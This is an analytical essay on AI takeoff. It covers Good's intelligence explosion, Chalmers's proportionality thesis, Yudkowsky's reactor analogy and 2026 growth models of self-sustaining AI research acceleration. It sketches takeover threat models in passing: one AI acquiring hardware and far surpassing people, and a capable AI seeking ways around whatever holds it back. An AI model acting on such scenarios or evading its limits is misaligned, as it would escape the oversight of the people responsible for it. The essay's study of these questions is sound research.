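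The first participant proposed a test in which someone invents a board game about as complex as chess and explains the rules to the model in writing. A model that wasn't general would play worse than an average person who had learned the game in the same way. He said that if a system could learn in completely new domains like this and didn't explode in capability, his view would be false, unless its developers had deliberately made it short-sighted. But he added that people would first have to settle how complex and how unfamiliar the game must be, and that he would probably not trust any such measure. He also never expected to see a language model meet his minimum standard for generality without exploding.

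His reasoning has this form:

1. If a system is general, its capability will soon jump.
2. This system's capability has not jumped.
3. Therefore it is not general.

The argument is valid. Similarly, we can conclude that a pan of water hasn't reached 100°C because it isn't boiling. But we know that water boils at 100°C because we can also measure its temperature with a thermometer. If the lack of a jump is the only evidence that a system isn't general, then "general" just means "able to jump", and step 1 is true by definition and no longer predicts anything about systems that are general in the ordinary sense.

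The forum participant did accept other kinds of evidence. He hoped researchers would learn to recognise general intelligence directly by looking inside a network. He also said he would change his mind if AI improved gradually until it could found new scientific fields. So his view is not circular in every form, but neither kind of evidence is available for now.

Models have come close to passing a test like the one he proposed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5's widest lead over other models was on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are simpler than chess but don't tell players the rules. No explosion has followed so far. OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2, ranked only second in Artificial Analysis (2026) when it came out in November. People who expect a jump could object that the games were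 too simple or too similar to the model's training data. They may be right, but the objection would be much stronger if they chose which games would count before a model had learned to play them.

Byrnes's version of the claim is easier to test, because he predicts several features of the system besides the jump. One is that it could learn to control a new robot without any special research, as a person can within a few hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic claims that the improvement extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do. If so, a language model can already do part of what Byrnes thought would require a different kind of AI. The robot score more than doubled in one version,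 but this was a jump in one domain. On a coding test, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%.

### What could count against a jump

To test the claim, its defenders and critics would first have to agree on what counts as general and what counts as a jump. They could define generality by a standard of performance on unfamiliar tasks and measure a jump against a forecast such as Epoch's. If the trend continues, Epoch's line will reach 169.9 at the end of 2026, and a model that sets a new record then has a 90% chance of scoring between 166.2 and 176.3. Suppose Epoch extended this range through 2027. If a system met the agreed standard and record scores stayed within the range for a year afterwards, that would be evidence against a jump.

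A score above the range would be harder to interpret, because a sudden improvement could come mostly from faster research rather than from generality. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast.

Experiments on single components would avoid this difficulty. A laboratory could train two versions of a model with the same computing power, give one lasting memory, and compare them on many unfamiliar tasks. If memory is the missing component, the version with memory should do far better even on tasks that have little in common. If it does better only on tasks that obviously require remembering, memory is probably not the missing component. One such negative result wouldn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who say there could be a dozen candidates, but a series of them would, as long as nobody kept adding candidates.

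Byrnes's claim would need a different test, because he expects the jump to come from an algorithm that nobody has found. If researchers built a learning system modelled on the cortex, got impressive results, and then needed thousands of person-years to bring it to human level, his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would be wrong.

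## The least capable system that could start a takeoff

An AI system that isn't general could still speed up AI progress if it is good at improving AI. The oldest argument that AI could speed up its own progress assumes a far more capable machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then follow.

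The argument uses only one of the many abilities in Good's definition, the ability to design AI. It applies equally to a machine that surpassed people at designing AI but couldn't write a novel or negotiate a contract. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore considers Good's condition sufficient for an explosion but far more than necessary. Other writers had already proposed a lower starting point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe a chain of events that begins with human-level AI. Yudkowsky thinks it could begin with a less capable system.

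### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument establishes only one step. If people built the ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design something better than itself. It doesn't follow that its successor can do the same. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) identifies the assumption that keeps the sequence going, which is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

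Suppose that each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no system will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, even if the sequence goes on forever. Chalmers considers diminishing returns like these perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

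The 100-fold figure assumes that intelligence has a meaningful scale. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence" and needs only some ability, such as programming, for which better systems can build systems that are better still. Other abilities will improve too if they correlate with it. For example, a series of ever better programming systems might become much better at science but no better at making peace.

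This version also doesn't require the first system to match human intelligence. Chalmers notes that a system far below human level could start the sequence if it could improve itself. He adds that people are the clearest example of designers who might do this, and that it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could.

### Yudkowsky's bounds

Yudkowsky tries to narrow down how capable the first system would have to be. At the low end, he considers natural selection, which produced human intelligence through mutation, recombination and differences in survival, without foresight or understanding of brains. So in principle, a process needs very little sophistication to design a human-level intelligence.

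But evolution needed an enormous amount of search. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> organisms lived before people appeared. Evolution may usually need far more than that to produce intelligent life, because we could only make the estimate on a planet where it had succeeded. Programs that imitate evolution can design useful radio antennas, but in 2013 they were nowhere near designing a spider's brain.

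Compared with natural selection, people search much less but think much better. Engineers took a tiny fraction of evolutionary time to build wheeled vehicles that outrun cheetahs and rockets that outfly falcons. But by 2013, people had worked on AI for about sixty years without starting an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI might succeed by having better ideas than natural selection and more ideas than human researchers.

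For example, suppose that a researcher tests one idea a day and one in ten works, so she finds an improvement every ten days. A much less intelligent program has only one good idea in 10,000, but it tests 5,000 a day, so it finds an improvement every two days. A program that made changes blindly, with one success in a billion, would take about 550 years to find its first improvement at the same rate of testing. The program with one good idea in 10,000 can therefore improve things five times as fast as the researcher, as long as tests take little time and compute and it is capable of finding some improvements.

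An AI could also use each improvement to find the next. Natural selection couldn't do this, because mutations were as random after it produced *Homo erectus* as before. If each improvement made the program in the example 1% faster at finding others, its rate of improvement would double after about 100 days, again after about 50 more, and again after another 25. This assumes that good ideas don't become harder to find, but most critics of the argument think they do.

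Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that a system below human research ability can hardly improve itself. His example is an optimising compiler, which translates programs into computer instructions and makes them run faster. Running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, so running it on that source code again produces the same result, and the improvement stops after one step. Yudkowsky adds that mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. If AI is like this, people will have to make most of the improvements until it can do computer science about as well as they can.

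For the high end, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is as good at computer science as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found the field, but thinks faster and runs many lines of thought in parallel. Yudkowsky argues that if this AI couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either, because it would have more and better ideas than they would. That seems right if both have the same equipment. Without the computers to test its ideas, the AI could still fail where a well-equipped laboratory would succeed.

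His median estimate is that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than the fast, parallel von Neumann. He says this is mostly based on "prior ignorance", because the range is wide and he thinks the true value is unlikely to fall in the relatively narrow regions near either end. The estimate is for projects that let an AI modify itself as soon as it can. A cautious project might require the AI to understand computer science well enough to prove its changes safe, which would raise the threshold.

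This reasoning is weak, because whether a region is narrow depends on the scale. If ability runs from 1 to 10,000, the midpoint is about 5,000 on a linear scale and 100 on a logarithmic one. If mice modifying mice is the right comparison, the threshold is at human research ability, which is much nearer the top of Yudkowsky's range. His bounds are more persuasive than his median, and they mainly show that the first system wouldn't have to surpass people at everything.

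Ignorance also affects Yudkowsky's estimate of when an explosion might happen. He pictures a frontier of systems that either search more than any earlier system of equal intelligence or think better than any earlier system that searched as much. Researchers had pushed this frontier many times without an explosion. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to reason about events that have never happened, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n failures. After ten failures, this is about 8%. The same assumptions give a 48% chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts. So he can think an explosion very unlikely at the next step but much more likely over several decades. The rule would give the same figures for an impossible event, so they don't help much in judging whether AI can explode.

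### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky illustrates self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission directly causes. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1, unless an outside source supplies neutrons.

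In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without those delayed neutrons, k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a nuclear explosion, k may be about 2.3.

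With k at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,150 neutron generations, whether the neutrons are prompt or delayed. The speed of growth therefore depends on k and on how long a generation lasts. An AI might find improvements to its software in hours, but a better chip is no use until someone has built a factory to make it. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if the fast improvements alone can sustain its growth.

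The comparison also shows how AI could speed up research a great deal without starting a takeoff. When k is below 1, one unit of improvement from outside produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) units. With k at 0.9, a laboratory would eventually get ten units of improvement for every one its staff contributed, but progress would fade if the staff stopped contributing. The least capable system that could start a takeoff by this route is the weakest one that raises k above 1 and keeps it there for some time.

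Yudkowsky describes three scenarios, each with an argument from its supporters.

| Value of k | Argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1: "intelligence fizzle" | Most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain | Millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one, and human workers remain cheaper |
| Slightly above 1: "intelligence combustion" | A world full of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially | AI raises economic growth gradually, eventually to a doubling every month to every year |
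| Far above 1 for fast improvements: "intelligence explosion" | Human evolution didn't need exponentially more effort for each gain, and people have never been able to upgrade their own brains | One AI rewrites its software, obtains more hardware and soon far surpasses people |

He attributes the middle view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. On this view, k can be above 1 for the whole economy even though no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. A population of systems, rather than one machine, would then cross the threshold.

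The reactor analogy shows what we would need to know about AI, but it isn't evidence about the value of k, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the reactor would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, and nobody can make a similar calculation for AI. Unlike uranium, a capable AI might also look for ways around whatever is holding it back.

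### If returns are logarithmic

The argument for a fizzle is that each equal gain in performance takes several times as much work as the last. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself would then gain about log(w). If it puts that gain back in as extra work, it reaches log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 10 and logarithms to base 10, the sequence is

1.0000, 1.0414, 1.0430, 1.0431, …

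The first reinvestment adds 4%, the second adds less than 0.2%, and the rest add almost nothing. In Chalmers's terms, the proportionality thesis fails here because returns diminish.

The sequence levels off so quickly partly because the original work is done only once. Suppose instead that the AI keeps working. Each day it does an amount of work equal to its current performance, and its performance is the logarithm of the total work done so far. Starting from a total of 10, its performance rises from 1 to about 3.5 after 1,000 days and keeps rising, though more and more slowly. Progress can therefore continue under logarithmic returns, although there is still no explosion.

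The units used to measure performance also matter. If each extra point let the AI do ten times as much useful work in a day, equal gains in points would mean exponential growth in work, and reinvesting that work could sustain progress. A critic who argues that AI would fizzle has to show that returns are logarithmic when measured by the ability to improve AI, not just by a test score.

### Objections from computational complexity

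Naam, the technology writer who criticised METR's chart, has tried to show that returns diminish because designing more intelligent minds gets harder. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, quotes his example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a new AI 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam seems to get the 70% by dividing the square root of 2, about 1.41, by 2.

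But by the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1. Naam's follow-up post uses a more consistent model, in which the team can build an AI of intelligence 2. An AI of intelligence I can then build one of intelligence 2√I. The sequence is

1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, …

and approaches 4. Each AI is better than the last, but there is no runaway growth. Naam concludes that almost any nonlinear difficulty would prevent one.

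Gwern replies that AI wouldn't need to improve forever to matter. In this model it ends up four times as intelligent as the team that built the first one, which could have enormous consequences. The model also assumes a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose the first AI has twice its makers' computing power, and the amount doubles with each generation. If computing power counts as much as intelligence, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and so on, even though the problem is as hard as before. But this growth is self-sustaining only if AI is also responsible for the extra computing power.

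Naam's wider argument draws on complexity theory, and Gwern reconstructs it as a chain of premises. He rejects or doubts five of them:

1. *Intelligent agents mostly face problems in hard complexity classes, such as NP-hard ones.* Those classifications usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, but programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the best possible length.
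2. *Agents can solve only small instances of such problems.* The same examples count against this premise, since an approximate answer is often good enough.
3. *The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.* Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem and ignores constant factors. A machine can have the same growth rate as a person and still be a million times faster.
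4. *Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.* In a competition, a small advantage can take the whole prize. An investor who does slightly better than the market every year can become very rich.
5. *Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.* Small advantages accumulate. From their chess ratings, Gwern calculates that the program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games, but in 99.8% of five-game matches (ignoring draws).

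He adds that developers can copy an AI, so many systems no better than people could transform the world together. The comparison with animals supports the same conclusion. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. If intelligence has diminishing returns to neurons, as Gwern believes, they didn't prevent people from taking over the planet.

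This is a convincing answer to the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI. Van Rooij's proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn has a similar flaw, since a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. But most of Gwern's replies concern what a capable AI could do in the world, while a takeoff depends on how much it could help build the next AI. A fivefold advantage in trade or war doesn't imply that k is above 1. Gwern concludes that complexity classes are of little use for arguing either side, and that setting real limits on AI would take a much more detailed analysis of how resources turn into capabilities.

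### Is there evidence of proportional returns?

The philosopher David Thorstad finds the main arguments for the proportionality thesis not particularly strong, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. One of these arguments comes from Chalmers, who observes that small differences between people's design abilities seem to have large effects. His example is Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance.

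Thorstad is right that this is weak evidence. Turing also had an excellent education and the work of earlier logicians to build on, and many people of similar ability never designed anything so important. The example also doesn't fit the proportionality thesis, which requires more intelligent designers to build more *intelligent* systems, because the computers of Turing's time were not intelligent.

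Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns comes from hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent, and Thorstad thinks they have improved by much less. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who expects faster chips to make AI proportionately more intelligent. It is harder to apply to an AI that improves its own software, because transistor counts don't measure how much better a more intelligent designer would be at designing AI. And since nobody knows what "33 million times as intelligent" means, we can't use the counts to work out exactly how far returns have fallen short.

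Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a decision not to proceed. People might refuse to build more capable systems, or the systems might decline to build successors. The proportionality thesis could still be true in that case, but not every system able to build a better one would do so.

### AI that learned from people

In 2013 Yudkowsky often described an AI that improves by rewriting its own code. This fits a hand-written program, where an engineer or the program itself can replace a slow procedure and benefit at once. A language model's abilities are mostly in billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody knows how to improve its reasoning by reading those numbers and correcting them one at a time. A model can write better training software or choose better data, but finding out how much that helps often takes a new training run lasting weeks or months.

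Like Fermi's delayed neutrons, these improvements can raise k above 1, but each generation takes longer than Yudkowsky's fastest scenario allows. Other improvements are quicker. For example, changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games without any retraining. The speed of a takeoff depends more on whether many such quick improvements remain, and whether a model could keep finding them, than on whether it can edit its own code.

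Tests that take a lot of time or computing power also weaken the case for a system that makes up for poor ideas by trying many of them. Testing 5,000 ideas a day is easy if each test takes a second, but impossible if each requires training a large model. Researchers try ideas on small models first, which helps only if the results carry over to large ones. A weak system with a lot of computing power could still make progress on parts of AI research that have quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster.

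Learning from people also changes the low end of Yudkowsky's range. If an AI is like a mouse trying to modify mice, it contributes little until human researchers have brought it up to their level in computer science. A language model learns from textbooks, research papers and working code, so it can become useful for AI research while it is still poor at many things that people find easy. OpenAI's research agents are already far more capable than the optimising compiler, but we can't tell from this whether k is above 1, because people still set the direction and do much of the remaining work.

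In the most local scenario Yudkowsky described in 2013, each project's AI has such unusual code that others can't use its improvements, and one system pulls far ahead. This now looks less likely, because most leading language models use variants of the same network design and learn from similar text. An improvement in one laboratory will often work in another once its staff hear about it. Hanson had argued that successful methods would make AI systems more alike, and Yudkowsky took the argument seriously. Secrecy could still give one project a lead, and Yudkowsky notes that if returns are high enough, even a short lead could be decisive.

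Good's and Chalmers's arguments did not depend on AI being programmed by hand. Good expected that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", like the brain. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would produce human-level AI, and thought that machine learning would lend itself to further improvement, since researchers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Yudkowsky's example of natural selection also still applies. Like natural selection, the algorithm that trains a language model works without any understanding of intelligence, yet it has produced systems that can help write its replacement.

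## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Yudkowsky's factor k measures how much further improvement each improvement causes, but nobody can calculate it for AI as Fermi did for uranium. Two papers from 2026 break it down into quantities that researchers could try to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, a standard tool of growth economics. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. Their conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are rearrangements of each other.

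### Elasticities around a loop

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a system to a given capability. If a capability that once took 100 units of computing power now takes 50, A has doubled. "New progress" below means the amount by which A rises in a month. With the number of researchers and chips fixed, the level of A affects new progress in two ways:

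- Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas. If a 1% rise in A changes new progress by s% through these effects, s is the self-feedback.
- Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same chips, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. If a 1% rise in A raises capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability raises new progress by b%, the whole loop raises new progress by b × c%.

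Suppose that A is 10% higher than it was. If the monthly rise in A is also 10% higher, A is still growing at the same percentage rate, so growth is exponential. Growth speeds up only if the monthly rise has gone up by more than 10%. The total elasticity therefore has to be greater than 1:

s + bc > 1.

Suppose s is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the elasticities stay constant, the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power of the total minus 1, or A<sup>−0.1</sup>. When A rises tenfold, the growth rate falls by about 21%, because 10<sup>−0.1</sup> is about 0.79.

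Now suppose AI becomes more useful for research, so b is 1.2. The total is then 1.1, and a tenfold rise in A makes the growth rate about 26% higher. The table shows how long each tenfold rise takes if A starts out doubling once a year. I call the two cases the weak loop and the strong loop.

| | Weak loop (total 0.9) | Exponential growth (total 1) | Strong loop (total 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold rise | 3.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |
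| Second | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Third | 5.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

### The same condition as a reproduction number

Burtsev measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Without delays, his model is

dx/dt = r f(x) e<sup>Φ(x)</sup>.

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, f(x) falls as research gets harder, and e<sup>Φ(x)</sup> is the boost from AI. The hardening rate, σ, is the proportional rate at which f falls as x rises. The realised feedback, g, is the proportional rate at which the boost grows. The reproduction number is

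R = g/σ.

If R is above 1, an improvement adds more to research productivity than the growing difficulty takes away, so its effects compound. They fade if R is below 1.

Burtsev calls his condition closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived, and a change of variable shows that the two agree. With constant elasticities, their model is dA/dt = rA<sup>s</sup>C<sup>b</sup>, where C is capability and equals A<sup>c</sup>. Let x be the natural logarithm of A, so that dx/dt is the growth rate of A. Dividing both sides by A gives

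dx/dt = r e<sup>−(1 − s)x</sup> e<sup>bcx</sup>.

This has the same form as Burtsev's equation. The hardening rate is 1 − s and the realised feedback is bc, so

R = bc/(1 − s).

The reproduction number R is above 1 exactly when bc > 1 − s, or equivalently when s + bc > 1. The weak loop has feedback of 0.4 and hardening of 0.5, so its R is 0.8. The strong loop has feedback of 0.6 and the same hardening, so its R is 1.2. If x is instead the logarithm of capability, the feedback and the hardening rate both double, so R doesn't change.

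The ratio makes sense only if s is less than 1, because otherwise research isn't getting harder in the relevant sense, but the sum works either way. Neither version contains r, the baseline research productivity, so in these simple models a laboratory that doubles r progresses faster but stays on the same side of the boundary.

### A half-year development cycle

So far, a better algorithm has helped research immediately. In practice, someone first has to train a new system with it, test the system and put it to work. Burtsev adds this delay, τ, and works out what happens to a small lead. Imagine two identical laboratories that share nothing, one of which finds a trick that puts it 1% ahead. Its lead, ξ, changes as follows:

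dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vgξ(t − τ),

where v is the current growth rate of A. The term with σ shrinks the lead, because the laboratory that is ahead faces harder problems. The term with g enlarges it, because the better AI of half a year ago is now helping with research. Both terms contain v, so the speed of progress doesn't decide which of them wins.

With the weak loop, the lead shrinks. With the strong loop, and A doubling once a year, it doubles in about ten years if there is no delay and in about twelve if the delay is half a year. Faster research shortens this time, but only up to a point. As v rises, the growth rate of the lead approaches

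ln R/τ = ln 1.2/0.5 ≈ 0.36 per year,

which means a doubling in about 1.9 years. A lead can go round the loop only twice a year, and each trip multiplies it by at most 1.2. If A were already growing 20 times as fast, the lead would still take about 2.4 years to double. A three-month cycle would halve the minimum doubling time. The limit applies only to how fast a lead grows. A itself can grow much faster.

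### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI capability goes to infinity in a finite time, which is more extreme than self-sustaining acceleration. In a continuous model with constant elasticities, A does this if the total is above 1. With the strong loop, each tenfold rise takes 79% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them take 14.4 years altogether.

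When a model predicts that a quantity will become infinite at a finite date, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes this as a sign that the model must stop fitting before that date, although it may fit well until then. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity at any date. For example, suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt is proportional to A log A. Its elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is always above 1, but A remains finite at every date.

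This exact equation might rarely apply, but Ord's second reason is much more general. AI improves in steps, and each trip round the loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite. Suppose the strong loop works in half-year steps, each adding what half a year at the current rate would add. After 14.5 years, when the continuous model has already reached infinity, A is about 1.6 million times its starting value.

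Ord proves that A reaches infinity in a finite time only if A grows without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. If the generations take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and A reaches infinity even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount. If they take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their sum has no limit, so A stays finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies it by an enormous number.

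A toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both requirements. In it, AI researchers run on computer chips and design faster ones. They take two years to double the speed of the chips, which lets them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that real generation times could approach zero. New chip technology can take decades, and better pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out soon if the AI model itself stays the same.

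Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth will speed up only while AI takes over research and shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a new, faster exponential, then level off as capability nears some ceiling. The new exponential could still be dangerous. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year, even without further acceleration.

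His argument also implies that a total elasticity above 1 this year is only some evidence for an explosion, because whether A would ever reach infinity depends on the whole future curve. The choice of scale matters too, as in Chalmers's argument, because the same progress can count as accelerating on one scale and steady on another. Even a small improvement can produce an infinite value. If a program goes from 99.9% to 100% correct on some kind of task, its time between failures becomes infinite. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could become infinite in a similar way, without the system being as intelligent as a person.

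### Fast progress below the boundary, ordinary progress above it

In Burtsev's model, a laboratory can cross the boundary without a more intelligent AI, because realised feedback is the gain that AI could provide multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. Suppose that in the laboratory with the weak loop only half of the potential gain gets through, because people don't have time to review the AI's code or enough chips to test its ideas. If the laboratory reorganises its testing and three quarters gets through, realised feedback rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the reproduction number from 0.8 to 1.2, which takes the laboratory across the boundary.

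Progress can also be very fast below the boundary. Suppose new progress is proportional to the number of researchers, which doubles every ten years. With self-feedback of 0.5 and no help from AI, efficiency eventually doubles every five years. With the weak loop added, it eventually doubles every year. In steady growth, the extra researchers have to make up the gap between the total elasticity and 1. The weak loop narrows this gap from 0.5 to 0.1, so the same hiring supports growth five times as fast, but the growth rate would start to fall if the hiring stopped.

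Conversely, a laboratory above the boundary may look ordinary at first. If A is growing at a rate that would double it in a year, then after a year it will be about 1.95 times its starting value with the weak loop and about 2.05 times with the strong one. No current measure of AI progress could reliably detect a difference that small. Burtsev concludes that researchers can't tell from the slope of a benchmark chart which side of the boundary AI is on. They would have to measure the feedback and the hardening separately, over several development cycles.

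### When research hardens

A laboratory can cross the boundary and then fall back. Suppose the strong loop uses up the easy ideas, which lowers self-feedback from 0.5 to 0.3. Feedback is then 0.6 and hardening is 0.7, so the reproduction number is about 0.86. The total elasticity is 0.9 again, and growth slows unless the laboratory adds researchers or chips.

Burtsev shows that this must happen if progress has a limit. He supposes that research productivity falls as capability approaches some maximum X:

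f(x) = (1 − x/X)<sup>β</sup>, so that σ = β/(X − x).

The hardening rate doubles by the time capability is halfway to the limit, X, and grows without bound after that. Unless the feedback also grows without bound, R falls towards zero. X is the limit of one way of building AI, so a major discovery could raise it and start another period of acceleration.

To illustrate the range of possible outcomes, he puts today's capability at 0 and the limit at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He sets β at 2, uses a half-year delay, and assumes that the share of AI's contributions that gets through rises from half to nearly all. He also assumes that AGI would take 24 years without feedback, based loosely on expert surveys. The peak reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formulas.

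| Scenario | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the boundary | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different outcomes, so these dates are not forecasts. The table is more useful for showing that little happens at the boundary itself. In the scenario that goes weakly above it, R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 when capability is around 0.11, and falls below 1 again at around 0.30, well before AGI. There is no sign of a sudden takeoff during that short period, but the system keeps the capability it gained. The smooth scaling scenario never reaches the boundary, yet it still reaches superintelligence about 22 years earlier than the scenario with no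 feedback.

### A network of laboratories

Laboratories also learn from one another through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each unit of improvement in one also causes 0.3 units in the other. One unit then leads to 1.1 units in the next round, 0.8 in the same laboratory and 0.3 in the other. Improvements therefore compound across the pair, though they would fade in either laboratory alone.

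Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix, with each laboratory's own reproduction number on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other cells. The reproduction number of the whole network is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which improvements eventually multiply in each round. For two laboratories at 0.8, it exceeds 1 when the product of the two transfers exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Sharing therefore has to go both ways, because if one laboratory publishes everything but learns nothing from the other, one of the transfers is zero and the network stays at 0.8.

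This makes precise the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, that the economy as a whole can sustain growth even though no single AI contributes much. An inspector who checked each laboratory separately and found them all below 1 could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole field.

Burtsev compares an open network of laboratories with a world of rival blocs that puts in 50% more research effort but shares less. The blocs reach AGI slightly sooner, after 9.0 years rather than 9.75, but then take about 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 2.8 for the open network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because he also gives the blocs a development cycle twice as long.

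### Abilities the loop needs

The condition does not require AI to be general. The loop involves only algorithms and the abilities that improve them, and each improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow part, which helps AI research, and a broad part, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow part appears in the condition for A to accelerate.

Broad ability might still rise as a by-product. Whether it accelerates depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capability rises when A rises by 1%. If the pass-through is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever A does. If it changes as A grows, the condition gains another term:

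s + bc + h > 1,

where h is the percentage change in the pass-through when A rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues call this term a superelasticity.

Suppose that the strong loop has an h of −0.2, perhaps because better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of data on most kinds of work. The sum is then 0.9 for broad capability but still 1.1 for A. When A rises tenfold, its growth rate goes up by 26%, but the growth rate of broad capability goes down by 21%, so AI would seem to people outside the laboratory to be slowing down.

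The distinction between narrow and broad is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration might cover many tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. These tasks are worth a lot of money, so "narrow" progress could greatly affect the economy while leaving other work almost unchanged.

### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computing power. Two of them go to a process that AI can't improve, and 98 go to a process that it can. Let w be the second process's share of the total cost, so that w starts at 0.98. A 1% improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by w%, but it also reduces w by (1 − w)%, because the other process now makes up more of the total. With the strong loop's numbers, overall efficiency accelerates while

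0.5 + 0.6w − (1 − w) > 1,

which means while w is above about 0.94. It drops below that level when the improvable process costs 30 units and the whole training run costs 32. Overall efficiency has then roughly tripled. It can keep rising as the cost falls towards 2 units, but more and more slowly.

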